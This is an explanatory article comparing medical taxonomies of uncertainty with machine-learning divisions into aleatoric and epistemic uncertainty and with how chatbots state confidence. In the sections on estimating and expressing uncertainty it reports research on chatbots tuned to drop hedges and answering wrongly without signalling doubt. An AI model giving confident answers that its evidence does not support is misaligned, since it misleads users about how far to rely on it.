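# Medical taxonomies of uncertainty and how AI says what it does not know

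## What does it mean for an AI to say it is uncertain?

Uncertainty communication means telling people what the speaker does not know, how large the gap is and, sometimes, why it exists. Physicians do this when they discuss a prognosis, and weather forecasters do it when they give a chance of rain. Since about 2022, machine learning researchers have worked on the same task for large language models. These models learn from huge collections of text and power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. People ask these chatbots about their health, and a fluent answer looks much the same whether it is right or wrong.

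Suppose a man with a sore shoulder asks a chatbot whether physiotherapy will clear up the pain without surgery. The chatbot says it probably will, and that it is 70% sure. That figure could reflect chance, if large trials have shown that about 70 in 100 patients like him recover with physiotherapy and no test can predict which ones. More searching then won't help him, so he has to decide whether to accept those odds and plan for the possibility that physiotherapy fails. But the evidence may instead be thin, such as two small trials that disagree. In that case it is worth asking a specialist, and waiting for a better trial if the shoulder allows it.

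Researchers may also have settled the question years ago, and the model may have learned little about it in training. The man should then look up the answer or have the chatbot search for it, which takes minutes. Or he may have left out a relevant fact. Suppose 90% of people with an inflamed tendon recover this way, compared with 50% of people with a torn one, and the two groups are equally common among those who ask. If the man mentions neither condition, the best single estimate is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%. Asking what his scan showed would change the estimate to 90% or 50%. This is underspecification, which is uncertainty that arises because the request leaves out facts or does not fully define the task.

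The figure of 70% is the same in all these situations, and more than one can apply at once. Experiments could test whether it would help the man to hear which ones apply to him. It is a separate question whether a model could tell him truthfully.

### Uncertainty, confidence and calibration

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) reviews how language models put uncertainty into words. It uses a broad definition from earlier work, in which uncertainty is whatever an agent acting in a world does not know, or knows only within limits. This includes chance, since nobody knows in advance which patients will recover. Confidence, a narrower concept, is a number between 0 and 1 that a system attaches to an answer, usually the probability it assigns to its most likely answer.

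Calibration means that stated confidence matches how often the answers are right. If a chatbot answers 100 different questions with 70% confidence in each answer, and about 70 answers are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 50 are right, it is overconfident, and if 90 are right, it is underconfident. When the questions are independent, chance alone typically moves the count by four or five in either direction, so 66 or 74 right answers would still be consistent with calibration. Formally, a model is calibrated if P(ŷ = y | p̂) = p̂ at every level of p̂, where ŷ is the model's answer, y is the correct answer and p̂ is the stated confidence.

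Researchers often combine the results for all confidence levels into one score, the expected calibration error. They sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, find the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of right answers, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the number of answers in its bin. If a model gives 100 answers at 70% confidence and gets 65 right, the gap is 5 points. If it also gives 300 answers at 90% and gets 225 (75%) right, the gap is 15 points. The expected calibration error is then (100 × 5 + 300 × 15) / 400, or 12.5 points.

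A perfectly calibrated model may still not help users tell good answers from bad ones. For example, a model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and attaches 70% confidence to every answer is perfectly calibrated. The score also does not show why the model is uncertain. A chatbot could be right 70% of the time when it predicts outcomes that depend on luck, and 70% of the time on settled facts that its training barely covered. If it gave 70% confidence in both cases, it would be equally well calibrated, although users should accept the odds in the first case and check a reference source in the second.

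### Estimating uncertainty and expressing it

Researchers estimate a model's uncertainty in several ways. They look at the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree, or ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability it assigns to "true". Expressing uncertainty is the further step of putting the estimate into a form the user sees, such as "I am 70% confident".

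Ulmer and colleagues note that a system can keep estimating uncertainty and expressing it separate, or merge them. If a separate method supplies the estimate, the model only has to communicate it. If a developer prompts the model to state how sure it is, the model does both in its reply. OpenAI's paper *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) showed early on that a model could learn to do both. A version of GPT-3, then the company's large language model, learned to follow each answer with a level such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence", without using the raw scores from which it computes word probabilities. The stated levels were well calibrated, and remained moderately so when the questions differed from those in training.

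When a chatbot is wrong without any sign of doubt, it may have lacked a usable estimate of its own unreliability, or it may have had one and failed to express it. Ulmer and colleagues describe a March 2025 test in which the Columbia Journalism Review gave chatbots snippets of news articles and asked for the publisher, date and headline. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer. Those figures alone don't show which failure explains its unhedged errors.

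Other work in the review suggests that expression is at least part of the problem. Developers commonly tune chatbots with a reward model, a second program trained on human ratings to predict which responses people prefer. Researchers who examined such reward models found that plain statements scored higher than statements with an added "I am certain", and that hedged statements received negative scores. Tuning with these scores favors dropping hedges, whatever the chatbot's internal estimate. However, another group found that the same kind of tuning made the models' internal word probabilities less calibrated but their stated percentages better calibrated. This is hard to explain unless estimate and expression can change separately.

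Ulmer and colleagues also put 250 trivia questions to six commercial models, varying only the role-play setting. The model might play an employee trying to impress a boss, a suspect under interrogation, or a citizen before a monarch. In strict hierarchies such as citizen and monarch, the models almost always expressed uncertainty, often with both a number and a hedge, while in a neutral setting most used one or neither. Across their experiments, the researchers measured calibration errors of up to 44%, and the match between hedges and wrong answers ranged from perfect to reversed. The models included Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both long since superseded, so current systems may not vary as much. The method is still a good way to check any claim that a chatbot's hedges reflect what it knows.

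An expression of uncertainty can be numerical ("a 70% chance") or verbal ("probably"), and both can be misunderstood. In studies that the review cites, people used and understood "possible" for probabilities from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. The interpretation also depends on the stakes. People took "possible" to mean a higher probability when it referred to deafness than when it referred to insomnia, although the two conditions were equally common. Speakers often round numbers, and listeners who are less comfortable with numbers can misread them. A chatbot's "70%" may also suggest a calculation that never took place. A vague word has some merit here because it does not imply a precise estimate. Speakers tend to prefer words while listeners tend to prefer numbers, so preferences do not settle which form to use.

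Grammar also affects how people respond to a statement of uncertainty. In one experiment, people found "it is 60% certain" more trustworthy and "I am 60% certain" more agreeable and engaging. To the man with the sore shoulder, "You have a 70% chance of recovery" sounds like a fact about shoulders, while "I am 70% sure" sounds like a fact about the chatbot.

Research on how AI expresses uncertainty has favoured numbers. Ulmer and colleagues surveyed 53 publications since 2022 and found that 61% of the methods used numerical expressions, while only 19% worked hedges naturally into the answer. Numbers are easy to extract and score, but a percentage doesn't include a reason for the uncertainty, so a large part of this literature covers how uncertain a model is, with little explanation of why.

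### Four meanings of "understanding uncertainty"

Ulmer and colleagues recommend that models explain the reasons for their uncertainty to increase trust. They offer this as a direction for research and acknowledge that explaining a model's answers is already hard, even without explaining its uncertainty. Researchers testing the recommendation would also have to decide what counts as success, because an experiment on "understanding uncertainty" can measure at least four different things.

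An experiment can test comprehension in the strict sense by asking participants what is unknown and why after they read the answer, using questions that have right and wrong answers. It can also measure appropriate reliance, which means accepting an AI's answer when it is right and rejecting or checking it when it is wrong. To measure this, the experimenter must know which answers are right and count acceptances separately for right and wrong ones. Trust in the source is an attitude, which participants can report on a rating scale. Experimenters can also look at what people do next and judge whether it is sensible for the kind of uncertainty they face. For example, if a man's scan result is missing from the conversation, it is sensible for him to supply it rather than search for more trials.

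A gain on one of these need not bring a gain on another, as reliance and trust show most plainly. If a chatbot gives 100 answers and 70 are right, a user who accepts them all makes 70 good decisions. Suppose the chatbot then adds a hedge to every answer, her trust drops, and she rejects 20 wrong answers and 20 right ones. She still makes 70 good decisions, by accepting 50 right answers and rejecting 20 wrong ones. An experimenter who looked only at wrong answers would report that the hedge cut overreliance from 30 cases to 10, while one who looked only at trust would report harm. She rejected a larger share of the wrong answers (20 of 30) than of the right ones (20 of 70), but her total of good decisions stayed the same because she rejected equal numbers of each.

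Trust also depends on things unrelated to uncertainty, including subject matter, previous interactions, warmth and how human the system seems, according to earlier work that Ulmer and colleagues cite. Studies of human speakers also found that confident people were persuasive at first but lost credibility once they proved wrong, while trust in people who had hedged held up better. An experiment that shows each participant a single answer and never reveals whether it was right could therefore find that hedging lowers trust, when a longer experiment would find that it raises trust.

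Understanding uncertainty and acting well on it are separate outcomes, and either can occur without the other. A patient may be able to explain that her prognosis is a matter of chance and still ask for one more test because waiting is unbearable. Two people who understand a risk equally well may choose differently because one of them minds risk less, and neither need be mistaken. A chatbot that only tells the man to check his scan result may send him to the right place without teaching him why the figure was 70%. A study that finds better comprehension has therefore not shown that decisions improved, and higher trust is not an improvement unless the answers warrant it.

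### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies that make ChatGPT and Claude, both publish documents that set out how their models should behave. The current version of OpenAI's document, the Model Spec, dates from 29 October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganisation around five values. One of them is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Two months earlier, OpenAI had added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises, according to its *Model Release Notes*.

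In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) already asked its models to be forthright about their knowledge and confidence and to clarify uncertainty whenever needed. It counted withholding information that would materially change the user's understanding as a form of lying. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new text with the old and judged them philosophically and practically similar.

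OpenAI has at times been more specific about kinds of uncertainty. In the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, it listed several reasons a model might be unsure, including limits of knowledge or reasoning, outdated information and doubt about what the user wants, and it asked models to communicate these accurately. It did not define these reasons as categories. The short statement of the honesty value in the 2026 version names no kinds of uncertainty. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and transparent about its own confidence and reasoning. This sets a standard for how much confidence to convey but does not sort uncertainty by cause.

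Neither document is evidence of what the models do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target and mentions calibrated expression of uncertainty among the behaviours that often need their own training techniques. It adds that explicit rules may never fully capture broader skills such as communicating uncertainty well.

Medicine and machine learning have both gone further than the developers in classifying uncertainty. In medicine, Han, Klein and Arora proposed a taxonomy in 2011 that classifies uncertainty by what causes it, what it is about and who has it. Machine learning researchers usually divide it into aleatoric uncertainty, which they attribute to chance or noise in the thing predicted, and epistemic uncertainty, which they attribute to what the model has not learned.

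## How do researchers in medicine classify uncertainty?

By 2011, researchers in nursing, psychology and communication had each listed the kinds of uncertainty that illness brings. Han, Klein and Arora reviewed several of these lists in *Varieties of uncertainty in health care* and proposed their own taxonomy. They argued that people in medicine often fail to tell kinds of uncertainty apart, although each kind may affect people differently and call for a different response. They found that the earlier lists had parts of what they needed, but that none covered the whole subject.

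### Earlier schemes

The best-known classification came from the nursing researcher Merle Mishel, who argued in 1988 that patients are uncertain when they cannot work out what the events of their illness mean. She described four dimensions: unclear signs about the state of the illness, complicated treatment and systems of care, missing information about the diagnosis and its seriousness, and an unpredictable course of disease. Babrow and Stone (2021), in *Theories of Communication and Uncertainty as a Foundation for Future Research*, counted nearly 2,900 citations of three of her works. The weakness of the scheme is that it ties each cause of uncertainty to one topic, such as complexity to treatment and unpredictability to the course of the disease. A patient whose treatment is simple but has unpredictable results doesn't clearly fit any of the four dimensions.

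Austin Babrow and two other communication researchers proposed five meanings of uncertainty in 1998. A patient may be uncertain because her situation has many interacting causes, because the information about it is incomplete or untrustworthy, because an outcome is only probable, or because she cannot fit the pieces of information together. The fifth meaning concerns her everyday assumptions about what it takes to know something. The list covers many causes of uncertainty, but it has no categories for what the patient is uncertain about, and it mixes properties of the information with how a particular person handles it. In a later version, Babrow separated uncertainty rooted in the nature of the world from uncertainty rooted in human knowledge. He also added doubt about whether things fall into distinct types, which patients may face when doctors disagree over whether two conditions are one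 disease.

In 2008, Kasper and colleagues asked people with cancer what they were unsure about and sorted the answers into eight concerns: diagnosis and prognosis, treatment, the cause of the illness, making sense of information, coping with the demands of the illness, relationships with other people, whether the physician deserved trust, and how much to take part in decisions. Nearly all of these are topics, so a patient who doubts that a treatment will work falls into the same category whether large trials have measured its success rate or nobody has tested it.

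The psychologist Michael Smithson had published a more general taxonomy of all ignorance in 1989. He separated what people ignore as irrelevant, including taboo subjects, from what they get wrong or know only in part. He classed uncertainty as one form of partial knowledge and divided it into vagueness, probability and ambiguity. Han, Klein and Arora built on this work, but Smithson had not designed it for medicine, and it does not cover what a patient is uncertain about or whether her doctor is uncertain too.

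Han, Klein and Arora classified each uncertainty by its source (what causes it), its issue (what it is about) and its locus (who has it). They treated these three dimensions as independent, so any source can occur with any issue and any person.

### Uncertainty as awareness of ignorance

The taxonomy defines uncertainty as "the subjective perception of ignorance", so a person must be aware of not knowing something to be uncertain about it. Ulmer and colleagues use a broader definition for language models, which covers everything an agent does not know. A patient who has never heard of a drug's side effect is ignorant of it but not uncertain about it. She becomes uncertain when her doctor mentions it and she starts to wonder whether she will get it, so learning more can make a person more uncertain.

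### Three sources: probability, ambiguity and complexity

Han, Klein and Arora explain the sources of uncertainty with the case of a woman with breast cancer who is considering treatment. If she has a 20% chance of benefit, about 20 in 100 women like her will benefit, but nobody can tell in advance whether she will be one of them. This source is probability, the randomness of future outcomes.

Ambiguity arises when the information about that chance is missing, imprecise, unreliable or conflicting. The woman's doctor may know only that her chance is between 10% and 30%. Experts may disagree about it, or there may be no evidence on patients like her. *Navigating Medicine's Uncertainties* (Frost, 2026) compares probability to a game with ordinary dice and ambiguity to one where the dice have an unknown number of sides. The term comes from decision theory, where Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961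 that most people prefer a bet with known odds to one with unknown odds, even when the known odds give them no mathematical advantage.

A single percentage can hide ambiguity, as with the 70% for the sore shoulder. The woman would hear "20%" whether the figure came from a dozen large trials that all found 20% or from averaging two trials that found 10% and 30%. Another trial would hardly change the estimate in the first case but could change it a lot in the second.

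Complexity refers to features of the matter itself that make it hard to understand. The woman's chance of benefit may depend on many characteristics, such as her age and the type of tumour. Just five characteristics, each either present or absent, make 32 combinations (2⁵), and each combination may have its own chance of benefit. Even if researchers knew all 32 figures exactly, she could find them too much to take in. In practice, a trial of 640 women would have an average of only 20 per combination, too few to know each chance exactly. Complexity can thus add to ambiguity, and all three sources of uncertainty can affect one decision.

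*Uncertainty in health care* (Han, Babrow and colleagues, 2019) links probability to aleatory uncertainty (chance) and ambiguity to epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge), terms that machine learning researchers also use. The boundary between the two can move when researchers explain part of what looked like chance. Frost gives the example of a severe reaction to allopurinol, a gout drug. Doctors once thought the reaction struck patients at random, but they now know that people with a particular gene variant have a nearly 100-fold higher risk.

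### Three issues: scientific, practical and personal

The "issue" is what the uncertainty is about. Scientific issues concern the diagnosis, causes, likely course and treatment of the disease. Practical issues concern the system of care, including the quality of a hospital and the steps a patient must take to get treatment. Personal issues concern the patient's life, such as relationships, goals and sense of meaning.

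Han, Klein and Arora illustrate these with a man who is considering surgery for prostate cancer. He may not know whether the operation will help him, how good his care will be, or what the operation will do to his relationships and plans. Because source and issue are independent, each of these doubts can have any of the three sources, as in these examples:

| | Scientific | Practical | Personal |
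|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability** | A known share of men benefit, and he may or may not be one of them | The hospital postpones a known share of operations | A known share of men lose sexual function, which could strain his marriage |
| **Ambiguity** | Trials disagree about the benefit | Nobody has published results for his surgeon | Few researchers have studied how couples cope afterwards |
| **Complexity** | The benefit depends on his age, his tumour and his other illnesses | Several clinics and an insurer share responsibility | The choice affects his health, work and family in different ways |

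A surgeon who talks only about survival rates addresses only the scientific issues. The patient may understand everything the surgeon says and still be unsure what to do, because he is mainly worried about his marriage.

### Locus and meta-ignorance

The locus of uncertainty is the person who has it. In the simplest version of the taxonomy, this may be the patient, the clinician, both or neither. A surgeon may know that trials disagree while her patient assumes that surgery is certain to work. Or the patient may be unsure whether a longer life is worth the side effects, without the surgeon knowing.

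Locus also helps with a problem that the sociologist Renée Fox described in 1957 and that Frost summarises. Doctors often cannot tell whether they lack knowledge that the profession has or the profession itself lacks it. If a trainee is unsure what a rash means but a specialist recognises it, only the trainee is uncertain, and she can ask the specialist. If both are unsure, the answer may be beyond current medical knowledge.

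When nobody is uncertain, the matter may be settled, or everyone may be in a state of meta-ignorance, not knowing that they do not know. Frost describes VEXAS syndrome, an inflammatory disorder that illustrates this. Researchers identified it in 2020 in 25 patients with mutations in a single gene. Before then, many such patients had met the criteria for other diseases. A doctor who confidently diagnosed one of those diseases could not have listed VEXAS among the things she was unsure about. The 2011 definition covers only conscious ignorance, so it would not count her ignorance of VEXAS as uncertainty.

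### Matching the response to the uncertainty

Han, Babrow and colleagues compare using the taxonomy to ordinary medical work. A clinician diagnoses the uncertainty, judges its prognosis (whether anything can reduce it) and then plans how to manage it. As with the man with the sore shoulder, the advice for chance is to weigh the odds, and the advice for ambiguity is to look for better evidence or ask a specialist. If the information is too complex, a decision aid can present it in smaller steps. A man who worries about his marriage may need a conversation about his values more than another statistic.

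The same researchers describe Brian Zikmund-Fisher's proposal for how precise a doctor should be. A patient comparing the benefits of two treatments needs percentages, but one who only needs to avoid being taken by surprise may be well served by hearing that a side effect can happen.

Frost, citing the 2011 paper, says that medicine has an "ideology of uncertainty reduction", a habit of always trying to eliminate uncertainty. Sometimes the right goal is to make a patient more uncertain. When the surgeon knows that trials disagree and her patient thinks surgery is sure to work, they cannot properly decide together until he shares her doubt. Han, Babrow and colleagues say this goal suits cases where the evidence is weak, and that doctors should then inform patients and give them time to decide. When a treatment is clearly beneficial, a doctor may have good reason to reduce uncertainty by reassuring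 or persuading the patient.

End-of-life care doesn't fit this pattern neatly. A doctor may give a dying patient a precise estimate of survival to make the prospect of death less uncertain, so that the patient considers comfort care instead of further attempts at a cure. This respects the patient's right to decide but can cause great distress, so some doctors withhold the prognosis. The taxonomy can help a doctor identify the kind of uncertainty, but it can't determine whether autonomy or well-being should come first.

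### When patients prefer to stay uncertain

In *Communication and Uncertainty Management* (2001), the communication researcher Dale Brashers proposed that people first judge what uncertainty means for them, and then try to reduce it, keep it or even increase it. Earlier researchers had often assumed that people want to reduce it. A patient who finds uncertainty distressing may look for answers, while one who sees it as a source of hope may avoid them.

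Babrow and Stone describe several studies that support this view. Brashers and colleagues found that people with HIV sought information when they disliked being uncertain about their illness, and maintained their uncertainty when they saw it as positive. Some people even withdraw from friends and family to avoid unwelcome information. Women with breast cancer whose outlook seemed hopeless judged supportive messages effective if the messages made them less certain of a bad outcome. In another study, older men whose doctors were monitoring early prostate cancer without treating it saw waiting as a way to keep their options open and remain hopeful.

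Brashers's theory was also the basis of a programme in which people with HIV helped others who had recently been diagnosed. Compared with a control group, participants became better at managing uncertainty about their illness, were less depressed and were more satisfied with their social support. This is good evidence for the programme as a whole, but it does not show that learning to distinguish kinds of uncertainty helped participants.

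Babrow and Stone object that a theory about increasing or reducing uncertainty can overlook differences in what people are uncertain about and why. For instance, two patients may both want to be less uncertain, but if one distrusts her doctor and the other cannot follow the statistics, more statistics would help neither. They recommend that nurses and doctors listen for the form of uncertainty a patient has and adapt what they say to it, and they call for research on which responses work for each form.

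### Does the taxonomy fit what doctors experience?

Han, Klein and Arora built their taxonomy from earlier theories and research, not from new data on patients or doctors. They call it a heuristic, meaning a practical aid to thinking. Eight years later, Han, Babrow and colleagues wrote that all such models can be more or less coherent and useful, but not true or false. The taxonomy can still fail as an aid if its categories do not suit real cases, or if knowing the category does not change what people do.

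Hamui-Sutton, Vives-Varela and colleagues (2015), in *A typology of uncertainty derived from an analysis of critical incidents*, began with cases. They asked residents (doctors in specialist training) at two hospitals in Mexico City to describe a recent unexpected event that had left them unsure what to do. From the reports of 128 residents, they derived five types of uncertainty:

- technical, when the doctor lacks the necessary theoretical knowledge;
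- conceptual, when she cannot apply what she knows to the case;
- communicational, when she cannot reach a joint decision with the patient;
- systemic, when resources are missing or the rules of the health system get in the way;
- ethical, when someone's behaviour conflicts with personal, institutional or social values.

The researchers then gave typical situations to another 120 residents and asked how they had handled the ones they had encountered. Consulting a senior physician was the most common response to every type of uncertainty and made up 49% of all responses. This gives reason to doubt that doctors already match their response to the kind of uncertainty. But trainees work in a strict hierarchy and often have to ask a superior, so the result does not show that one response is best for every type. The seniors may also have given different advice for different types.

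Pomare, Churruca and colleagues (2019), in *A revised model of uncertainty in complex healthcare settings*, examined the 2011 taxonomy more directly. They searched for research on uncertainty among healthcare professionals, found 2,285 articles and kept 94. Some of the uncertainties in these studies did not fit when they tried to sort them by issue. They proposed a revised model that added ethical uncertainty and systems uncertainty, and argued that different issues are often interrelated.

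*Navigating the uncertainty* (Krastev, Krajden and colleagues, 2023) compares the two models and shows that Pomare and colleagues placed ethical uncertainty under personal issues and systems uncertainty under practical issues. These additions therefore kept the three main categories. The review by Pomare and colleagues covered only professionals and checked the issues in the taxonomy, so it gives little reason to accept or reject the division into probability, ambiguity and complexity.

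The argument about overlap is more important. According to Krastev and colleagues, Pomare's group thought the 2011 taxonomy implied that uncertainties occur in isolation. In a hospital, they clearly occur together. A doctor who doesn't know when a scanner will be free also doesn't know when she will have a diagnosis, and her patient doesn't know whether to cancel a family trip. But a classification can distinguish these issues without implying that they occur separately, just as doctors distinguish diabetes from heart disease although many patients have both. Overlap causes problems when two people would label the same case differently, or when someone deals with one issue and overlooks the others.

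Han and Djulbegovic (2019) replied in the same issue of the journal, in *Tolerating uncertainty about conceptual models of uncertainty in health care*. In their own paper that year, Han, Babrow and colleagues accepted that the taxonomy is not exhaustive and has no specific categories for conflicting health information, moral beliefs, or legal and financial concerns. It may also be too detailed for some purposes and too general for others, so they advised users to expand or simplify it as needed. They added that it is purely descriptive and does not explain why people become uncertain. These concessions make the taxonomy easier to defend but harder to test, because users can add almost any category that turns out to be missing.

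Researchers continue to use the 2011 taxonomy flexibly, as a common starting point rather than a settled standard. *Uncertainties of healthcare professionals and informal caregivers in rare diseases*, a systematic review, draws on its three dimensions and mentions that other studies have modified it for particular settings. In *What aspects of clinical uncertainty are addressed by published competencies*, Jack, Hancock and colleagues (2026) reviewed 44 studies of doctors and medical students, using the 2011 paper's definition of the three sources. They found that no single model covered every aspect of uncertainty relevant to evidence-based medicine, so they combined several into a new framework.

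### An adaptation for genome sequencing

Han, Babrow and colleagues cite clinical genome sequencing as an example of how to adapt the taxonomy. In this test, a laboratory reads large parts of a patient's DNA to look for variants that may affect health. The adapted version keeps the dimensions of source, issue and locus but divides them more finely, drawing partly on interviews with six experts.

The taxonomy splits ambiguity into three types. Conceptual ambiguity comes from inadequate models of how genes cause disease or inadequate ways of classifying diseases. Methodological ambiguity comes from problems with the test, such as a damaged sample or a relevant variant the laboratory did not measure. Clinical ambiguity comes from gaps or errors in the patient's medical or family history. The taxonomy also divides complexity into cases where many genes contribute to one condition, one gene has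 many effects, or a person's surroundings change what a gene does. The locus, meaning who is uncertain, can now also be families, laboratory staff, researchers or policymakers.

A hypothetical case illustrates the value of the finer divisions. Mark is 37 and has high cholesterol. Sequencing reveals a variant that raises his risk of muscle damage from statins, the usual drugs for his condition. His doctor doesn't know how strong the evidence for this link is, or whether she should prescribe a statin. The laboratory scientist knows that the test misses other variants that could raise or lower the risk. Mark wonders whether he will have to give up running and lose the friends he runs with.

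Mark also finds the genetic information hard to understand, but he may not know that the evidence is weak. Because his doctor told him about the variant and advised care with certain statins, he may assume that the danger is well established. If so, his doctor could correct this false certainty by sharing her own doubt. She may not know how much running matters to him unless she asks.

The doctor can use the taxonomy as a checklist for such a conversation, but going through every item could overwhelm the patient, because people can attend to only so much at once. Uncertainty can also frighten people or lead them to put off decisions. The researchers who adapted the taxonomy for genomics left open how much each patient should hear, but suggested that this probably depends on the patient's goals and concerns.

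## How does machine learning classify uncertainty, and is its division sound?

Medical researchers designed their taxonomies for conversations between people, while machine learning researchers wanted something a program could calculate. Most machine learning researchers use only two categories, aleatoric (chance) and epistemic (missing knowledge). They usually say that more data can reduce epistemic but not aleatoric uncertainty. However, researchers disagree about what "reduce" means, and several recent papers argue that the two-way division fails.

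### From engineering to machine learning

The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have long been used in the study of probability, and engineers used them to analyse risk before they became common in machine learning. In *Aleatory or epistemic? Does it matter?* (2009), the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian and Ove Ditlevsen asked whether the distinction is real. According to Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci's *Position* (2025), the two engineers concluded that whoever builds the model chooses the label. An engineer uses it to tell her colleagues whether she intends to reduce an uncertainty, calling it epistemic if she does and aleatoric if she doesn't. For example, she might treat uncertainty about the strength of a bridge's steel as aleatoric, then relabel it epistemic when she decides to test the beams.

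Machine learning researchers mostly took a firmer view. The terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" became popular after 2017, when Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal used them in work on computer vision and described epistemic uncertainty as the kind that enough data can explain away. In their widely cited survey, *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019) illustrate the difference with two questions: whether a tossed coin will land heads or tails, and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer 50% in both cases, but looking up the answer is possible only for the question about the word.

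The survey also describes where uncertainty enters when a program learns from examples. Each example pairs a description x, such as a patient's age and symptoms, with an outcome y, such as recovery. Patients with the same description can have different outcomes, so even the exact probabilities p(y | x) would not determine the next patient's outcome. Hüllermeier and Waegeman call this uncertainty aleatoric. The program's probabilities may also be wrong, either because it had too few examples or because its designers chose a type of model that cannot represent the true relationship between x and y, such as a straight line for a curved relationship. They count the uncertainty from both causes as epistemic.

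They acknowledge that the distinction may not matter to a program that has to answer immediately, since it would act on a 50% forecast the same way whatever the reason for the forecast. The distinction matters when the program can decline to answer, wait or look for more information.

### The standard formula

To put numbers on the two parts, researchers usually measure uncertainty as entropy. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the entropy in bits is

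H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

Entropy is 1 bit when p is 50%, the most uncertain forecast, and 0 when p is 0% or 100%. At 10% or 90%, it is about 0.47 bits.

Researchers then work with several plausible models instead of one. A common method is to train an ensemble, a group of neural networks that start from different random settings. If θ stands for one of the plausible models, the standard formula is

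H[p(y | x)] = E_θ[H[p(y | x, θ)]] + I(y; θ | x).

The left side is the total uncertainty, the entropy of the models' average forecast. The first term on the right is the average entropy of the individual forecasts, and researchers read it as aleatoric uncertainty. The last term, the mutual information, measures how much the models disagree, and they read it as epistemic uncertainty.

Suppose two equally weighted models forecast whether a patient will recover, and their average forecast is 50%. The total is then always 1 bit, but it can divide in different ways:

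| Model A | Model B | Total | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 10% | 90% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 0% | 100% | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

In the middle row, each model's forecast has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the average is also 0.47, and the remaining 0.53 bits of the 1-bit total measure the disagreement between the models. If a doctor found out which model was right, her forecast would change from 50% to 10% or 90%, and her uncertainty would fall from 1 bit to 0.47. In the top row, the models agree, so finding out which was right would not reduce her uncertainty.

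In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2025) describe the terms of this formula as the most widely used mathematical definitions of the two kinds of uncertainty. Researchers now also apply the formula to language models, as in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026).

The formula is a mathematical identity, so its parts always add up to the total. Whether the parts measure what their names suggest depends on the set of models. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026) point out in *Position* that reading them this way assumes the models can represent the true process. Two models trained on the same faulty records might both forecast 50% for patients who have a 90% chance of recovery. The formula would then give an epistemic part of zero, even though better records could correct both forecasts.

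### Conflicting definitions

Researchers also use other definitions, and Kirchhof and colleagues list seven schools of thought with conflicting principles. Their clearest example is the bottom row of the table, where the program has narrowed the possibilities to two models, one giving 0% and the other 100%. If epistemic uncertainty means disagreement between models, it is at its maximum in this example. But Lisa Wimmer and colleagues argued in 2023 that epistemic uncertainty should fall as the set of plausible models shrinks. By that standard it is close to its minimum, because only two models remain.

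Two coins show why both answers can seem reasonable. One has either two heads or two tails. The other is bent, and any chance of heads from 0% to 100% is equally likely. For both coins, the forecast for heads on the next toss is 50%. Under the disagreement definition, the epistemic part is 1 bit for the two-sided coin and only 0.28 bits for the bent coin. Alamri, Caprio and Brown calculate the same amounts in a different unit in *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026). If epistemic uncertainty instead depends on how many models are still plausible, the bent coin has far more of it.

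One definition measures how much the forecast would improve if the program learned the truth about the coin, and the other measures how many possible truths remain. A single toss reveals everything about the two-sided coin, while a toss of the bent coin only moves the forecast from 50% to 67% or 33%. Both quantities are worth knowing, but a user who sees "high epistemic uncertainty" cannot tell from that phrase which one the program measured. Under another definition, epistemic uncertainty is high when a case is unlike the training data, so the 0% and 100% forecasts alone do not determine whether it is high.

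Researchers also disagree about what "aleatoric" means. A program that fits a straight line to a curved relationship will make errors however many examples it sees. Some researchers call these errors aleatoric because more data cannot remove them. Others, including Hüllermeier and Waegeman, call them epistemic because a better type of model could remove them.

Alamri and colleagues demonstrated the problem on a simulated task where they knew the true probabilities. They trained neural networks of different sizes on 20,000 examples each. The smallest networks, with one or two internal units, made predictions that were more uncertain than the true probabilities justified. More data could not have helped much, so a researcher using the two-way split would probably have attributed the excess uncertainty to noise. The excess disappeared in larger networks.

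An extra measurement can also reduce uncertainty that looked aleatoric. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating the two parts together, calls this reformulating the problem. The man with the sore shoulder had a 70% chance of recovery when the chatbot had no information on whether his tendon was inflamed (90% chance of recovery) or torn (50%). The entropy of the 70% forecast is 0.88 bits. After a scan it would be 0.47 bits for an inflamed tendon or 1 bit for a torn one, an average of 0.73. A program that did not account for scans would treat all 0.88 bits as chance, although a scan removes 0.15 of them on average.

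### Two labels for more than two quantities

Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that these conflicts arise because researchers have only two labels for at least four things they want to discuss: how uncertain a model is now, how much of that uncertainty more data would remove, how good its predictions are, and how much the outcomes themselves vary. As a result, different quantities get the same name.

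"Aleatoric uncertainty" can refer to the variation in the training data, the variation in the data used for testing, the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited training, or the average-entropy term in the standard formula. These can all differ. The term in the formula only estimates, from the model's current beliefs, what would remain after unlimited training. In the 10% and 90% example, the estimate is 0.47 bits. But if the true chance of recovery is 50% and the program eventually learns this, the full 1 bit will remain, including the 0.53 bits that had looked reducible.

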